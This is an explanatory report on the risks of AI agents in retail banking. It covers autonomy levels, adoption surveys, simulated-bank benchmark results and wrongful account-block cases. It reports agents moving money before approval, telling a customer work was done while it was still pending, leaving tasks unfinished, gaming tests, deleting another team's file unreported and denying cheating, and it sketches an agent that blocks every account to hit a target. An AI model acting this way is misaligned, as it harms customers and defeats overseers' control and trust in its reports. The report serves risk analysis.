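# How autonomous AI agents in retail banking can wrongly block accounts, decline credit and file regulatory reports at scale

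## What AI agents do inside a retail bank

Retail banks provide individuals and small businesses with accounts, cards, payments and loans. They have automated much of this work for decades, first with fixed rules and later with statistical models that score each transaction or applicant. They have recently begun to add AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) that plans steps and uses software tools to change records, move money or send messages. Banks use agents to investigate fraud, prepare credit decisions and draft reports to the authorities. If a bank also lets an agent act on its findings, the agent can mistakenly lock a customer out of an account, deny an applicant a loan, or put an innocent person's name in a police database.

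Because AI agents are new, most of the documented harm at scale comes from older banking software. Most measurements of agents come from simulated banks. The two kinds of evidence support different conclusions, so it matters which kind a finding rests on.

### One fraud alert, handled three ways

In a hypothetical case, someone uses a phone the bank does not recognise to send £1,800 from a customer's account to a new payee at two in the morning. The bank's monitoring system raises an alert, a signal that a transaction or customer may need investigation.

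A fixed rule might require the bank's software to hold any payment above £1,000 that goes to a new payee from a new device. The software checks only those three conditions, so anyone who reads the rule can predict the result.

A scoring model is a formula that engineers fit to past transactions, some of them fraudulent. It takes in many facts about a payment (the amount, the hour, the age of the device record) and returns one number, say 0.91, as an estimate of the chance of fraud. The bank picks a cut-off, say 0.85, and holds any payment that scores higher. Many such models use gradient boosting, a method that adds up a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. Gradient boosting models were the most common type in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct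 Authority (FCA), and made up 32% of all the AI uses that firms reported. A scoring model uses only the inputs its engineers chose and cannot look up other information.

An agent starts from the alert and a goal, such as resolving the alert under the bank's fraud policy. It might query the account history, find a note of a call last Tuesday in which the customer mentioned a new phone, then search for the payee and find a roofing firm that forty other customers have paid. It then picks a tool to close the alert, message the customer or hold the payment. A different alert would lead to different steps, and no programmer wrote the sequence beforehand. A plain language model, given the same alert, would produce a paragraph about it. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, lists four abilities that an agent has and a plain language model lacks: breaking a goal into tasks, calling outside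 tools and data, keeping track of its progress between steps, and revising its plan.

The extra reading could spare the customer with the leaking roof a false positive, in which a bank wrongly flags a legitimate customer or transaction as suspicious. It also allows errors that a rule would not make, since the agent may misread the call note or open the wrong customer's file. Agents mostly supplement the older systems. A rule or scoring model still raises the alert, and the agent then reviews it.

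### The three jobs

An account block is any measure that stops a customer using money or a card, from a temporary hold to a freeze or closure. An agent that handles blocks investigates an alert, then recommends a block or places one itself. Placing and lifting blocks are both urgent, because stolen money can leave within seconds and a customer blocked by mistake cannot pay for anything until someone lifts the block.

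When someone applies for credit, the agent collects their credit file, verifies their income, fills in the lender's forms and proposes or makes a decision. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice with its reasons, so the agent's job also includes explaining the decision accurately.

Banks file two main kinds of report with the authorities. A suspicious activity report is a confidential statement that the bank suspects crime. It depends on judgement and much of it is narrative, so it is an obvious task for a language model. A threshold report is due whenever a transaction, usually in cash, exceeds a fixed amount. An ordinary rule can trigger it, but the sums and customer details must be correct.

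### How much an agent does without approval

The harm an agent can do in any of these jobs depends heavily on its autonomy level, meaning how much it does without a person's approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels, adapted from automated driving. An agent's level depends on what it does and who takes over when it cannot continue. The paper is a working draft, and its first author formerly led the US regulator of national banks.

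| Level | What the agent does | Who takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests; a person performs the task | No handover, since the person is already doing the work | A research tool drafts a summary that an analyst publishes |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | The person | A tool drafts one client email, which a manager edits and sends |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps; a person approves every material action | The person | A loan agent pulls credit data, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses before each write to the bank's systems |
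| T3 | Handles the whole task within set limits and asks for help when uncertain | The person, after a handover | A trade-surveillance agent closes low-scoring alerts with written reasons and escalates unfamiliar patterns |
| T4 | Acts within set limits with no approval at the time; software blocks anything outside them | The system itself, by moving to a tested safe state; a person learns of it afterwards | Card-fraud software approves or declines a payment within milliseconds |

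A deployment whose limits nobody has specified gets the label U, for unprofiled, which Hsu and colleagues treat as a fault to fix.

The T4 example is probably a scoring model rather than an agent, because it answers in milliseconds. Banks are therefore already familiar with T4. But the card model can only approve or decline a payment. An agent at the same level, with enough tools, could act on a single misreading by declining the payment, freezing the account, writing to the customer and starting a report.

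The level describes a particular deployment, so the same product can run at T2 in one bank and T3 in another. It depends on how staff use the agent as well as on its settings. Hsu and colleagues count a nominal T2 agent as T3 if staff approve whatever appears on the screen, because nobody is checking the agent's work.

### How hard each action is to undo

A description of an AI agent should cover what its actions can do as well as how autonomous it is. Hsu and colleagues worry less about an agent that reads files all night unsupervised than about one that drafts a wire transfer for a person to release with a single click. They therefore sort actions into twelve classes, from those with no side effects to those that extend the agent's own powers.

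| Class | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions, read case files | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse | Score, simulate, reconcile | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Narratives, emails, draft filings | Full |
| A4 Recommend or route | Proposed outcomes, escalations, priorities | Full |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, tickets, customer-record updates | Reversible |
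| A6 Commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, contact a third party | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Place a hold, block a card | Partial |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire, execute a payment | None |
| A10 File with a regulator | Submit a suspicious activity or currency report | None, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy software | None, and adds risk |
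| A12 Delegate | Create sub-agents, grant credentials | Amplifies the agent's reach |

The order reflects the consequences of each action as well as its reversibility, so a message to a customer ranks below a hold even though the message is harder to take back.

Closing a case falls in A6, since the bank can reopen it if someone has a reason to look at it again. Holds and card blocks fall in A8. The "partial" label seems right for a hold because staff can release the money in a minute but cannot undo a rent payment that bounced in the meantime. Permanently closing an account is more serious because the customer has to find another bank, so it arguably belongs below A8 in the table. Drafting a regulatory report is only A3, but filing it is A10, even though filing can take one click and leave the text unchanged.

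Hsu and colleagues give no class for refusing credit, so each step of a refusal has to be classified separately. When an agent records a refusal in the lender's own system, the act resembles closing a case and fits A6. Once the lender tells the applicant, the refusal is also an external communication, A7, and becomes hard to reverse because the applicant may give up a house purchase or borrow elsewhere at a worse rate. A8 and A9 fit badly, since no money moves and no transaction takes place. A completed refusal therefore fits best in A7, though it carries more legal weight than most messages in that class because United States law requires the notice. That requirement is an argument for a class nearer A10, but a lender can reconsider a refusal the next day and make the loan, whereas it cannot recall a suspicious activity report. A bank that holds the notice back until a person has read the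 file keeps a wrong refusal in A6, where it is still easy to correct.

Han reaches a compatible view with a coarser scale, in which an agent assists, recommends, acts with approval or acts autonomously. In credit work, fetching data counts as assisting and proposing terms as recommending. An agent acts with approval when it issues terms that a person has approved, and autonomously when it can "approve, deny, or price" a loan itself. The same model may be used at all four levels, which differ in how much the bank must later be able to explain.

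The risk of an action depends on both its class and the agent's level of autonomy. At T2, an analyst reviews a hold before it takes effect and can see which account it will affect. At T3, the agent places the hold itself and asks for help only if it detects something odd, so there is little protection when the agent is confidently wrong. At T4, bank staff learn of the hold only after it is placed, and the customer may well notice it before they do.

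Chains of agents blur these boundaries. Hsu and colleagues point out that one agent can retrieve data, another can build a transaction and a third can submit it, together performing an action that none could perform alone. In a fraud team, a recommendation to block an account is fully reversible while a person reads it, but it becomes a hold if a second agent treats it as an instruction.

### How much autonomy banks use now

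In 2024 the Bank of England and the FCA reported that 55% of the AI uses described by 118 responding firms involved some automated decision-making, and that only 2% were fully autonomous. The figures are now dated, and little can be learned from them about agents because only 17% of the uses involved foundation models, the broad class that includes language models.

The two regulators published their next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 firms answered the detailed questions on agents. Of these, 80% had agents in use, and the same share used agents to support decisions. Some 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval only for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

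The 2% figures for 2024 and 2026 aren't comparable, because the first is a share of AI uses and the second is a share of firms, or about two of the 105. The 2026 figure probably also understates how many agents act alone. An agent at T4 works without approval but inside fixed limits, so a firm running one might well report it among the 46%. Much of that 46% may not involve customers. Productivity and coding agents were the most common types, and at most 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year to start payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes. Automated messages to customers were more common, at 16% of firms.

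The respondents included insurers and investment firms as well as banks. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) describes the survey as voluntary. Firms that use agents may have been more willing to complete the long version, in which case 80% is too high for the sector as a whole. Still, adoption has probably exceeded some expectations. The research firm Gartner had predicted that 40% of financial firms would use agents by the end of 2026, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

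Another widely quoted figure for agent autonomy covers mostly firms that kept people closely involved. CIO Dive reported that 62% of financial firms in a study by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, had deployed agents, and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. The software vendor Cognetryx gives a breakdown that appears to come from the same study, since its upper three groups add up to 93%. Of the firms with agents, 55% allowed limited autonomy with active human oversight, 33% let agents act alone inside set guardrails, and 5% granted high autonomy. Agents monitored for fraud and money laundering at 41% of firms.

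In most financial-crime deployments at named banks, AI agents only research cases and recommend actions. First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), a US bank with $34.6 billion in assets, has adopted compliance agents from Nasdaq Verafin, according to the supplier's *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*. The bank told Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, that agents halve the time it takes to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. Its fraud investigators also use a generative AI assistant, and Pindrop's *How Fraud Assist Brought AI Efficiency to FNBO’s Fraud Case Investigation* reports that it saves 11 to 13 minutes a case. These figures come from the bank and its suppliers, and they mainly measure how fast investigations are, not whether they lead to wrongful blocks.

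The banking-software company FIS is building a Financial Crimes AI Agent with the AI developer Anthropic. According to FX News Group's *FIS collaborates with Anthropic to bring agentic AI to banking*, the agent gathers evidence from a bank's systems, compares the activity with known patterns of laundering, and passes the highest-risk cases to investigators. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were to be among the first users. Payments Industry Intelligence's *FIS and Anthropic take aim at banks’ AML burden* reports that compliance staff keep responsibility for final decisions. This is A4 at most on the scale of actions, and nominally fully reversible. But the agent's ranking also determines which cases busy investigators open first, and may leave some cases unopened.

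In lending, the Singaporean bank DBS has agents that draft credit assessments of corporate borrowers for about 1,500 employees, according to Hsu and colleagues. This work is similar to retail lending but is not an example of it.

Agents that act are harder to trace to a named bank. techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026), a trade body report, describes real-time agentic fraud detection in live contact centres, but an agent that can detect fraud can't necessarily block an account. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, discusses a global survey in which around 21% of firms had taken agents beyond the pilot stage. Burges Salmon guesses that these are mostly fintechs (young, technology-led financial companies) using products with enough banking rules built in to run with higher autonomy on narrow, repetitive tasks.

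## How agents fail at banking tasks in tests

A simulated bank lets researchers set tasks with known answers and inspect every record an agent changes. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, October 2026) tested agents on 50 tasks in two simulated banks. The agents were built on four models: Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model attempted each task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts. The agents fully succeeded in 34% to 55% of attempts, depending on the model and the kind of task.

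### The simulated banks and the grading

Each simulated bank contains customer records, transaction histories, contracts, policies and emails, with tools for searching and changing them. In 25 "single-turn" tasks, the agent receives one assignment and must finish it without further instructions. In 25 "multi-turn" tasks, it assists Marcus Tan, a relationship manager played by a language model under scripted rules. Marcus supplies facts, approves or refuses requests, and sometimes changes an instruction partway through the task.

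Software checks the bank's records to confirm, for example, that the right sum reached the right account and that approval came before payment. GPT-6.1 Sol assesses what is hard to check by rule, such as whether an email describes the work truthfully. An attempt scores zero if it fails any mandatory requirement, and it passes fully only if it meets every requirement that counts towards the score.

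| Model | Full passes, single-turn (of 200) | Full passes, multi-turn (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 110 (55.0%) | 85 (42.5%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84 (42.0%) | 88 (44.0%) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77 (38.5%) | 73 (36.5%) |
| Grok 4.7 | 68 (34.0%) | 73 (36.5%) |

The standard is strict, but 399 of the 461 single-turn attempts that fell short scored zero rather than earning partial credit. The ranking of the models is less certain, because 25 tasks is a small sample. Sol's 55% has a 95% interval of 39.5% to 70%, and the differences between models on multi-turn tasks were inconclusive.

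### One task, from instruction to finished record

In a multi-turn task called Halvorsen, a business customer has sold a truck that secures a loan from the bank. The agent has to repay the loan from the sale money, divide what is left, arrange delivery of the title and write a settlement statement.

The agent's goal here, to settle the sale as the customer wishes, is sound. A bank might instead tell the agent to clear settlements as fast as possible, which would give it a reason to skip every pause the task requires.

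Marcus reports a payment of $48,000, but the signed bill of sale includes a $1,450 credit for tyres, so only $46,550 has arrived. After repaying $33,953.34 on the truck loan and $2,490.75 in interest on the customer's credit line, $10,105.91 is left.

The customer wants to keep part of $10,105.91 for payroll and put the rest towards the credit line, but has not said how much to keep. Marcus, who passes on the customer's instructions, is temporarily away. In one attempt, Grok asked for the figure, waited, learned that it was $6,000 and divided the money accordingly. In another, Grok noted that nobody had given a figure, moved the full amount into the customer's operating account and offered to change it later. Marcus then accepted this, which Rupawalla attributes to a limitation of the simulation. An agent fails the test even if it guesses $6,000 correctly. This is reasonable because an agent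 that guesses will be wrong with some other customer.

The last step is the report. In its careful attempt, Grok told the customer that the bank's claim on the truck "is being released", which was true. In the attempt where it had guessed, it said the claim "has been released". Marcus had approved that wording, but it was false because Grok's own request still asked another department to sign and send the papers. The retail banking equivalent would be telling a customer that a card works again while the request to unblock it is still in a queue.

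Agents that got one step right often got another wrong. Opus divided the money correctly in all eight attempts but met the requirement on the title's status in only four. Sol met that requirement every time but divided the money correctly only twice.

### Facts misread or left out

Agents often found the relevant fact and then failed to use it. In one task they had to work out how much of a $40,000 credit facility was still available for paying suppliers. The answer was $7,686.22, after subtracting $11,313.78 already borrowed and $21,000 of other commitments. In all 32 attempts, agents instructed payments above that limit, and in 31 they instructed exactly $19,000, the amount left if the $11,313.78 is not subtracted. In the attempt that Rupawalla traced, Sol had read the loan record showing the amount already borrowed.

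Another task involved crediting a business customer for two returns, less processing fees of $137.80 and $206.40. An agent could deduct the fees from the credits or charge them separately. In 27 of 32 attempts the agent did both, and every model made this mistake in at least five of its eight attempts. The customer ended up $344.20 short in 23 of the 27. In the other four, Grok also overlooked an earlier refund and paid the customer too much overall. Each posting looks reasonable by itself, so a reviewer who approved them one at a time could easily miss the error.

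In fraud work, an agent with the same weakness could block a customer for using an unfamiliar phone, even after reading the note that explains the phone.

### Action without permission

The multi-turn tasks require approval before certain actions, including large payments and fee waivers. Rupawalla audited nine tasks for loan payments, transfers and loan draws above $25,000, and for waivers. Agents took at least one such action in 255 attempts, and in 41 of those attempts an action had no matching approval.

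| Model | Attempts with a covered action | No prior approval | Above the approved sum | Below the exact approved sum | All approval failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Grok 4.7 | 67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sol's five underpayments all come from the Halvorsen task. Sol had approval for exactly $33,973.81 and paid the correct amount, $33,953.34, which was $20.47 less. A bank might well treat that as a paperwork fault. Leaving those cases out lowers the failure rate from 16% to 14%.

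The other cases are harder to excuse. In one, Gemini had approval to transfer $43,650 and then found evidence that supported $51,800. It submitted a request for the larger sum, read that the request was still pending, and transferred the money less than two minutes later. The amount was right, but approval arrived about three minutes after the transfer.

The simulated bank's software carried out that transfer anyway, so only the agent's compliance with the policy stood in the way. A real bank could set up an agent at level T2, where a person approves every material action, and enforce the pauses through written instructions alone. These results suggest that such an agent would sometimes act as if it were at T3 or T4. (How well human approval works when software does enforce it is a separate matter.)

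### Unfinished work

In 574 of the 800 single-turn attempts, the graders accepted the agent's main decision. In 173 of those 574, or 30%, the agent then failed to complete the required actions. Grok left 48 of 127 accepted decisions incomplete, Opus 39 of 127, Gemini 40 of 145 and Sol 46 of 175.

The gap was widest in work that resembles compliance. In one task, agents had to separate a customer's receipts into those with evidence of their source and those without, then open follow-up requests for the unresolved ones. The graders accepted the analysis in 30 of 32 attempts, but agents completed the whole task in only one. Agents confused one record's identifier with another's, left the draft file unchanged, or created requests without linking them to the customer's case, which may mean the requests never reach the person who should deal with them.

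The Brenneman task is the closest to a held payment in a retail bank. The agent has to keep funds on hold and arrange for someone to verify the beneficiary. Sol arranged the verification in all eight attempts, Gemini in two, Opus in one and Grok in one. The last three models mostly kept the money safe but left no way for the hold to be lifted. In retail banking, a legitimate customer would be waiting for a check that nobody requested. A test that checked only whether the agent stopped a risky payment would miss this failure.

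Clearer instructions may help. In a small pilot on a different task, agents completed the required work item in all four runs when the prompt listed the outcomes the bank needed, and in none of the four runs without the list. Four runs are too few to rely on, but adding such a list takes little enough effort for a bank to try it.

Agents also damaged records while updating them. In 31 of 32 attempts at an equipment-finance task, agents replaced a review note and dropped its statement that the supporting papers were already attached for a colleague's decision. The papers were not lost, but a later reviewer, human or agent, would start from a less complete history.

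### Success in every attempt

An agent that succeeds once may fail when it repeats the task. The statistic pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. The similar-looking pass@k requires only one success in k attempts, so a high score is much easier to get.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. At a 99% success rate, that chance is about 92%.

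Rupawalla estimates pass^k for each task from its eight recorded attempts. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. If six attempts succeeded, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 54%. Pass^8 is zero because two attempts failed. The model's score is the average over all the tasks.

This average can't be calculated from the overall success rate. Sol passed 55% of single-turn attempts. If it had had a 55% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been below 1%. It was 32% because Sol passed eight of the 25 tasks every time, though it never passed five others. Grok was less consistent. On multi-turn tasks, it passed 22 of 25 at least once but none all eight times, while Sol passed 14 at least once and five all eight times. A bank could test Sol and assign it only the tasks it handles consistently, but it would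 be harder to find tasks that are safe to give Grok.

Agents can also repeat exactly the same error. In a task about dividing $40,000 among three business partners, Gemini and Grok failed in 15 of 16 attempts, with the same wrong payments each time. They overpaid one partner by $165 and underpaid the other two, but the total was correct. An agent that misapplies a rule in this way will make the same mistake for every customer in the same position, and checking the total won't reveal it.

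The ordinary success rate is more useful than pass^k for estimating how many customers an agent harms. An agent that handles 10,000 alerts with 90% accuracy will get 1,000 wrong on average, whether or not its errors are independent.

### How far the results apply to retail customers

Many of the 50 tasks concern commercial clients' equipment loans, supplier payments and collateral. None tests whether an agent would block accounts in bulk or wrongly refuse consumers credit, so the failure rates can't be used to estimate how often agents would do either.

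A few tasks come closer to those jobs. In one, agents had to correct the reasons for an adverse credit decision and identify what a new review would need. Only three of 32 attempts fully passed. In another 25, the graders accepted the main answer but found the required actions incomplete. In a second task, agents had to add up a customer's cash deposits and refer them for review under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law on reporting possible money laundering. Fourteen of 32 attempts passed. The third task was about a request to send money to someone else, and one mandatory requirement covered both handling under that Act and not tipping off the customer. Opus failed that requirement in all eight attempts, while Sol passed the whole task every time.

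Another doubt is that models under test also helped run the tests. Grok 4.7 played Marcus for every model, including itself, and the two graders, Sol and Opus, were also tested. Sol's grades, which produced the main results, don't seem to have favoured Sol. On single-turn tasks, Sol gave its own attempts an average score of 0.638, and Opus gave the same attempts 0.645. The two graders agreed on about 97% of individual judgements, though they could be making the same mistakes. In 780 of 800 multi-turn attempts, the graders saw only shortened records of what the agent's tools had returned, and Rupawalla could not establish whether the missing text would have changed a grade.

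The tasks are private, which keeps them out of training data but means that researchers without access cannot rerun them. OpenAI has released a newer version of Sol since the test, so current success rates may be higher.

### Retail tasks in τ-Knowledge

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) is a better match for work with ordinary customers. It simulates customer support at a financial technology company, with 97 tasks such as replacing cards, disputing transactions and opening accounts. The agent has to find the company's rules in 698 documents, some of which also name tools that the agent can use only after finding them there. On average, a task requires 18.6 documents and between nine and ten tool calls.

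The best agent, built on GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt. The highest pass^4 was 13.4%. Finding the documents was only part of the difficulty. Even with exactly the documents each task needed, the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, completed only 39.7% of tasks.

In one example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card. The card's rules and transaction history require the agent to cancel it instead. An agent that freezes the card as asked chooses the wrong kind of account block.

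Shi and colleagues used language models to sort the failed attempts by cause and describe the four most common and informative patterns:

- In about 23% of failures, agents searched inefficiently or made assumptions when a request was vague. Asked for the best referral bonus, many assumed that the customer meant credit cards.
- In about 14.5%, they mishandled products whose terms depend on one another, for example by choosing a bonus rate over a savings account with a higher basic rate.
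- In about 5%, they did things in the wrong order. The simulated bank automatically rejects a higher credit limit while a customer has a disputed transaction pending, so an agent that files the dispute and then immediately requests the increase causes a refusal unrelated to the customer's finances.
- In about 4%, they trusted the customer too much. Many agents paid out on disputed transactions because the customer said the bank had approved them, even though the system had shown the dispute as still under review.

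Of these results, the ordering error comes closest to a consumer being wrongly declined. It is also easy to overlook because the bank's rule works exactly as written.

The scores don't show whether agents improved between March and October, because the two tests differ in tasks and grading. Shi and colleagues compare the final state of the database with the correct one. An agent that guessed the right payroll figure in Halvorsen would pass under that method, whereas Rupawalla also checks whether the agent had permission. The simulated customers in the earlier test were fairly reliable, and annotators found serious errors in only four of the 194 conversations they reviewed. But the models in that test are now several generations old, and current ones would probably score higher than 25.5%. Two other recent tests, BankerToolBench and APEX-Accounting, cover investment banking and accounting.

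### Badly chosen goals and agents that game them

Simulated banks generally give agents sensible goals, but real employers also set targets, which can reward the wrong behaviour. In an article for the consultancy Deloitte, Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that resolves customers' cases as fast as possible by denying claims too aggressively. The article also lists failures that can arise in any job, including exposing one customer's data to another, repeating a task endlessly, and obeying instructions that a criminal has hidden in the agent's input.

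Tests provide evidence that agents game targets, though most of it comes from outside banking. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards based on the results. According to the Anthropic study *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, models sometimes learn to cheat instead of doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking, and the industry has no general solution.

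The security company Gray Swan measured how often this happens in ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds the rates for Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%), Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

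A model that cheats more often in tests doesn't necessarily ignore approval rules more often in banking tasks. Grok 4.7 cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs but was the only model with no approval failures in the simulated bank. Opus 5.5 rarely cheated but acted without approval in 11 of 61 attempts. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the view that such cheating is a warning for settings where more is at stake, and it may be. But exploiting a flaw in a score and ignoring an approval rule are different faults, so a bank would need to test for both.

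Telling an agent how its work will be judged can be enough to make it cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen a teammate's work. In a similar case during the development of Bank-World, Gemini was about to post a single $204 credit when it reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions, and not one", and split the sum. The customer lost nothing, but the agent had acted on a grading rule it had imagined.

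A bank that scores a fraud agent on cases closed would give it the same kind of opportunity to take shortcuts. Suppose the agent has 400 alerts to clear by morning. It could investigate them all, dismiss them all with a stock explanation and let real fraud through, or block every account and mark the alerts as resolved, which would lock innocent customers out of their money. Its score would be the same each way. If the bank also penalised missed fraud but not wrongful blocks, blocking every account would become the safest way to score well. Nobody has published a test of this in a simulated bank, so how often agents would take either shortcut is unknown.

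Keeping the target out of the agent's instructions should make the agent less likely to take shortcuts. But managers who compare several models or prompts and keep whichever closes the most cases may still choose one that leads to shortcuts, even if no agent sees the score.

Telling agents not to take the shortcut only partly works. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that stern instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models had cases in which the instructions increased it. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Constantin (2026) writes in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests would not admit to cheating when asked. An agent's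 own statement that it investigated an alert is therefore weak evidence, and a log of the files it opened is better evidence.

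## Wrongly blocked accounts

The alert on the £1,800 payment to a roofer was reasonable, since thieves also use new phones to pay new payees at two in the morning. The bank harms the customer only if it blocks the account and then takes too long to find out that the payment was genuine.

### From alert to release

A block typically starts with an alert and leads to an investigation, after which the bank either releases the money or closes the account.

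Once a rule or scoring model has flagged a payment, an agent can collect background information, such as recent calls and other customers' payments to the same payee. The customer could often resolve the alert with a short answer but doesn't yet know about it. If the agent asks "did you make this payment?" at this point, the later steps may be unnecessary, provided the message doesn't go to a thief who has the customer's phone.

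The bank then decides how much to block. It can hold the single payment, stop the card, stop all outgoing payments or freeze the whole account, and an agent with tools for all four has to choose between them. Holding the £1,800 payment delays a roof repair, while freezing the account also stops the customer from paying rent and buying groceries, and may cause incoming wages to be rejected.

During the investigation, an agent can request documents, compare an invoice with the payment and recommend a decision. The customer may struggle to respond because the block has closed the usual channel, for example by locking the app. Documents that do arrive may never reach the right case. The agent may also never request the check that would release the money, as happened in most attempts at the simulated Brenneman task.

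To release an account, someone has to lift the restriction in every system that applied it. An agent may mark the case as resolved but leave the card blocked. If the bank closes the account instead, the customer still has to recover the balance. Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego, says that Bank of America suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 in it. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports that he was suing to get the money back eighteen months later. His case shows how long recovery can take, but it isn't evidence of how AI agents behave.

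A bank can lift a wrong block, but it may never recover stolen money that leaves after a wrong release. A cautious bank might therefore let an agent block accounts but require a person to unblock them. The agent could then block accounts faster than staff can review and unblock them.

### How many blocked customers are innocent

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 accounts and criminals are using 1,000 of them. Its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If the bank blocks every flagged account, it blocks 900 fraudulent accounts and 9,990 legitimate ones. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent, is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%.

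The detector is right about 99% of innocent customers, yet eleven out of every twelve blocked accounts are innocent. This happens because innocent accounts outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more blocks than all the real fraud. In general, if p is the share of accounts that are fraudulent, r the share of fraud caught and f the share of innocent accounts wrongly flagged, then

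precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

If staff can review 500 blocks a day, they need about 22 days to clear the queue. The table varies the two error rates.

| Fraud caught | Innocent accounts wrongly flagged | Guilty accounts blocked | Innocent accounts blocked | Precision | Days to review all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% | 102 |
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 22 |
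| 99% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% | 22 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% | 4 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% | 2 |

Catching 99% of fraud instead of 90% barely helps innocent customers, but cutting the share of them wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.1% spares about 9,000 and shortens the queue to four days. The detector must flag no more than about one innocent customer in 1,100 for at least half of the blocks to be correct.

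If staff review the cases in random order, an innocent customer waits about 11 days on average. Across 9,990 people, that adds up to roughly 109,000 days without access to an account. The calculation also assumes that all the blocks happen at once and no more follow. If the bank places 600 new blocks a day and reviews 500, the queue grows by 100 a day.

An agent could help by reading each case before the bank places a block. Suppose it correctly clears 90% of the innocent accounts and mistakenly clears 10% of the guilty ones. The bank then blocks 810 guilty and 999 innocent accounts, precision rises to 45%, and staff can finish the reviews in under four days. But 90% is a generous assumption, given how often agents failed whole tasks in simulated banks. The benefit also depends on the agent looking at evidence that the detector didn't use, because an agent that treats a high fraud score as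 proof will confirm the detector's mistakes.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

Banks are tempted to stop reviewing cases when the queue is long. In 2020, Bank of America stopped reviewing the cases of people who received unemployment benefits on its prepaid debit cards, issued under contracts with 12 US states. Two regulators penalised the bank in July 2022. The fullest account is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022), which the bank agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

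Until late September 2020, Bank of America investigated when a cardholder reported that someone else had taken money. Staff might compare the location of the transaction with the cardholder's home, look at footage from a cash machine or contact the cardholder. Claims surged that summer as millions of people lost their jobs in the pandemic. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* acknowledges that some people filed false claims to get extra money.

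On 28 September the bank began running every such claim through an automated filter with three indicators. If a claim met any of them, the bank rejected it and froze the card account without further investigation. Someone who reported a theft could therefore lose access to the rest of their money, and the bank refused new benefit payments into frozen accounts.

Requiring only one indicator out of three makes wrong flags more common. If each indicator wrongly flagged 1% of honest claims and their errors were independent, the three together would flag almost 3%. (The figures are only an illustration.)

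The bank had reason to expect mistakes. According to an internal presentation that September, finding fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". The bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back.

A fault in the rollout delayed some of the harm. From 4 October to 2 December, the bank rejected flagged claims but failed to freeze the accounts as intended. After discovering the problem, it froze most of them together on or about 17 December, shortly before Christmas, cutting off customers who had used their cards normally for weeks.

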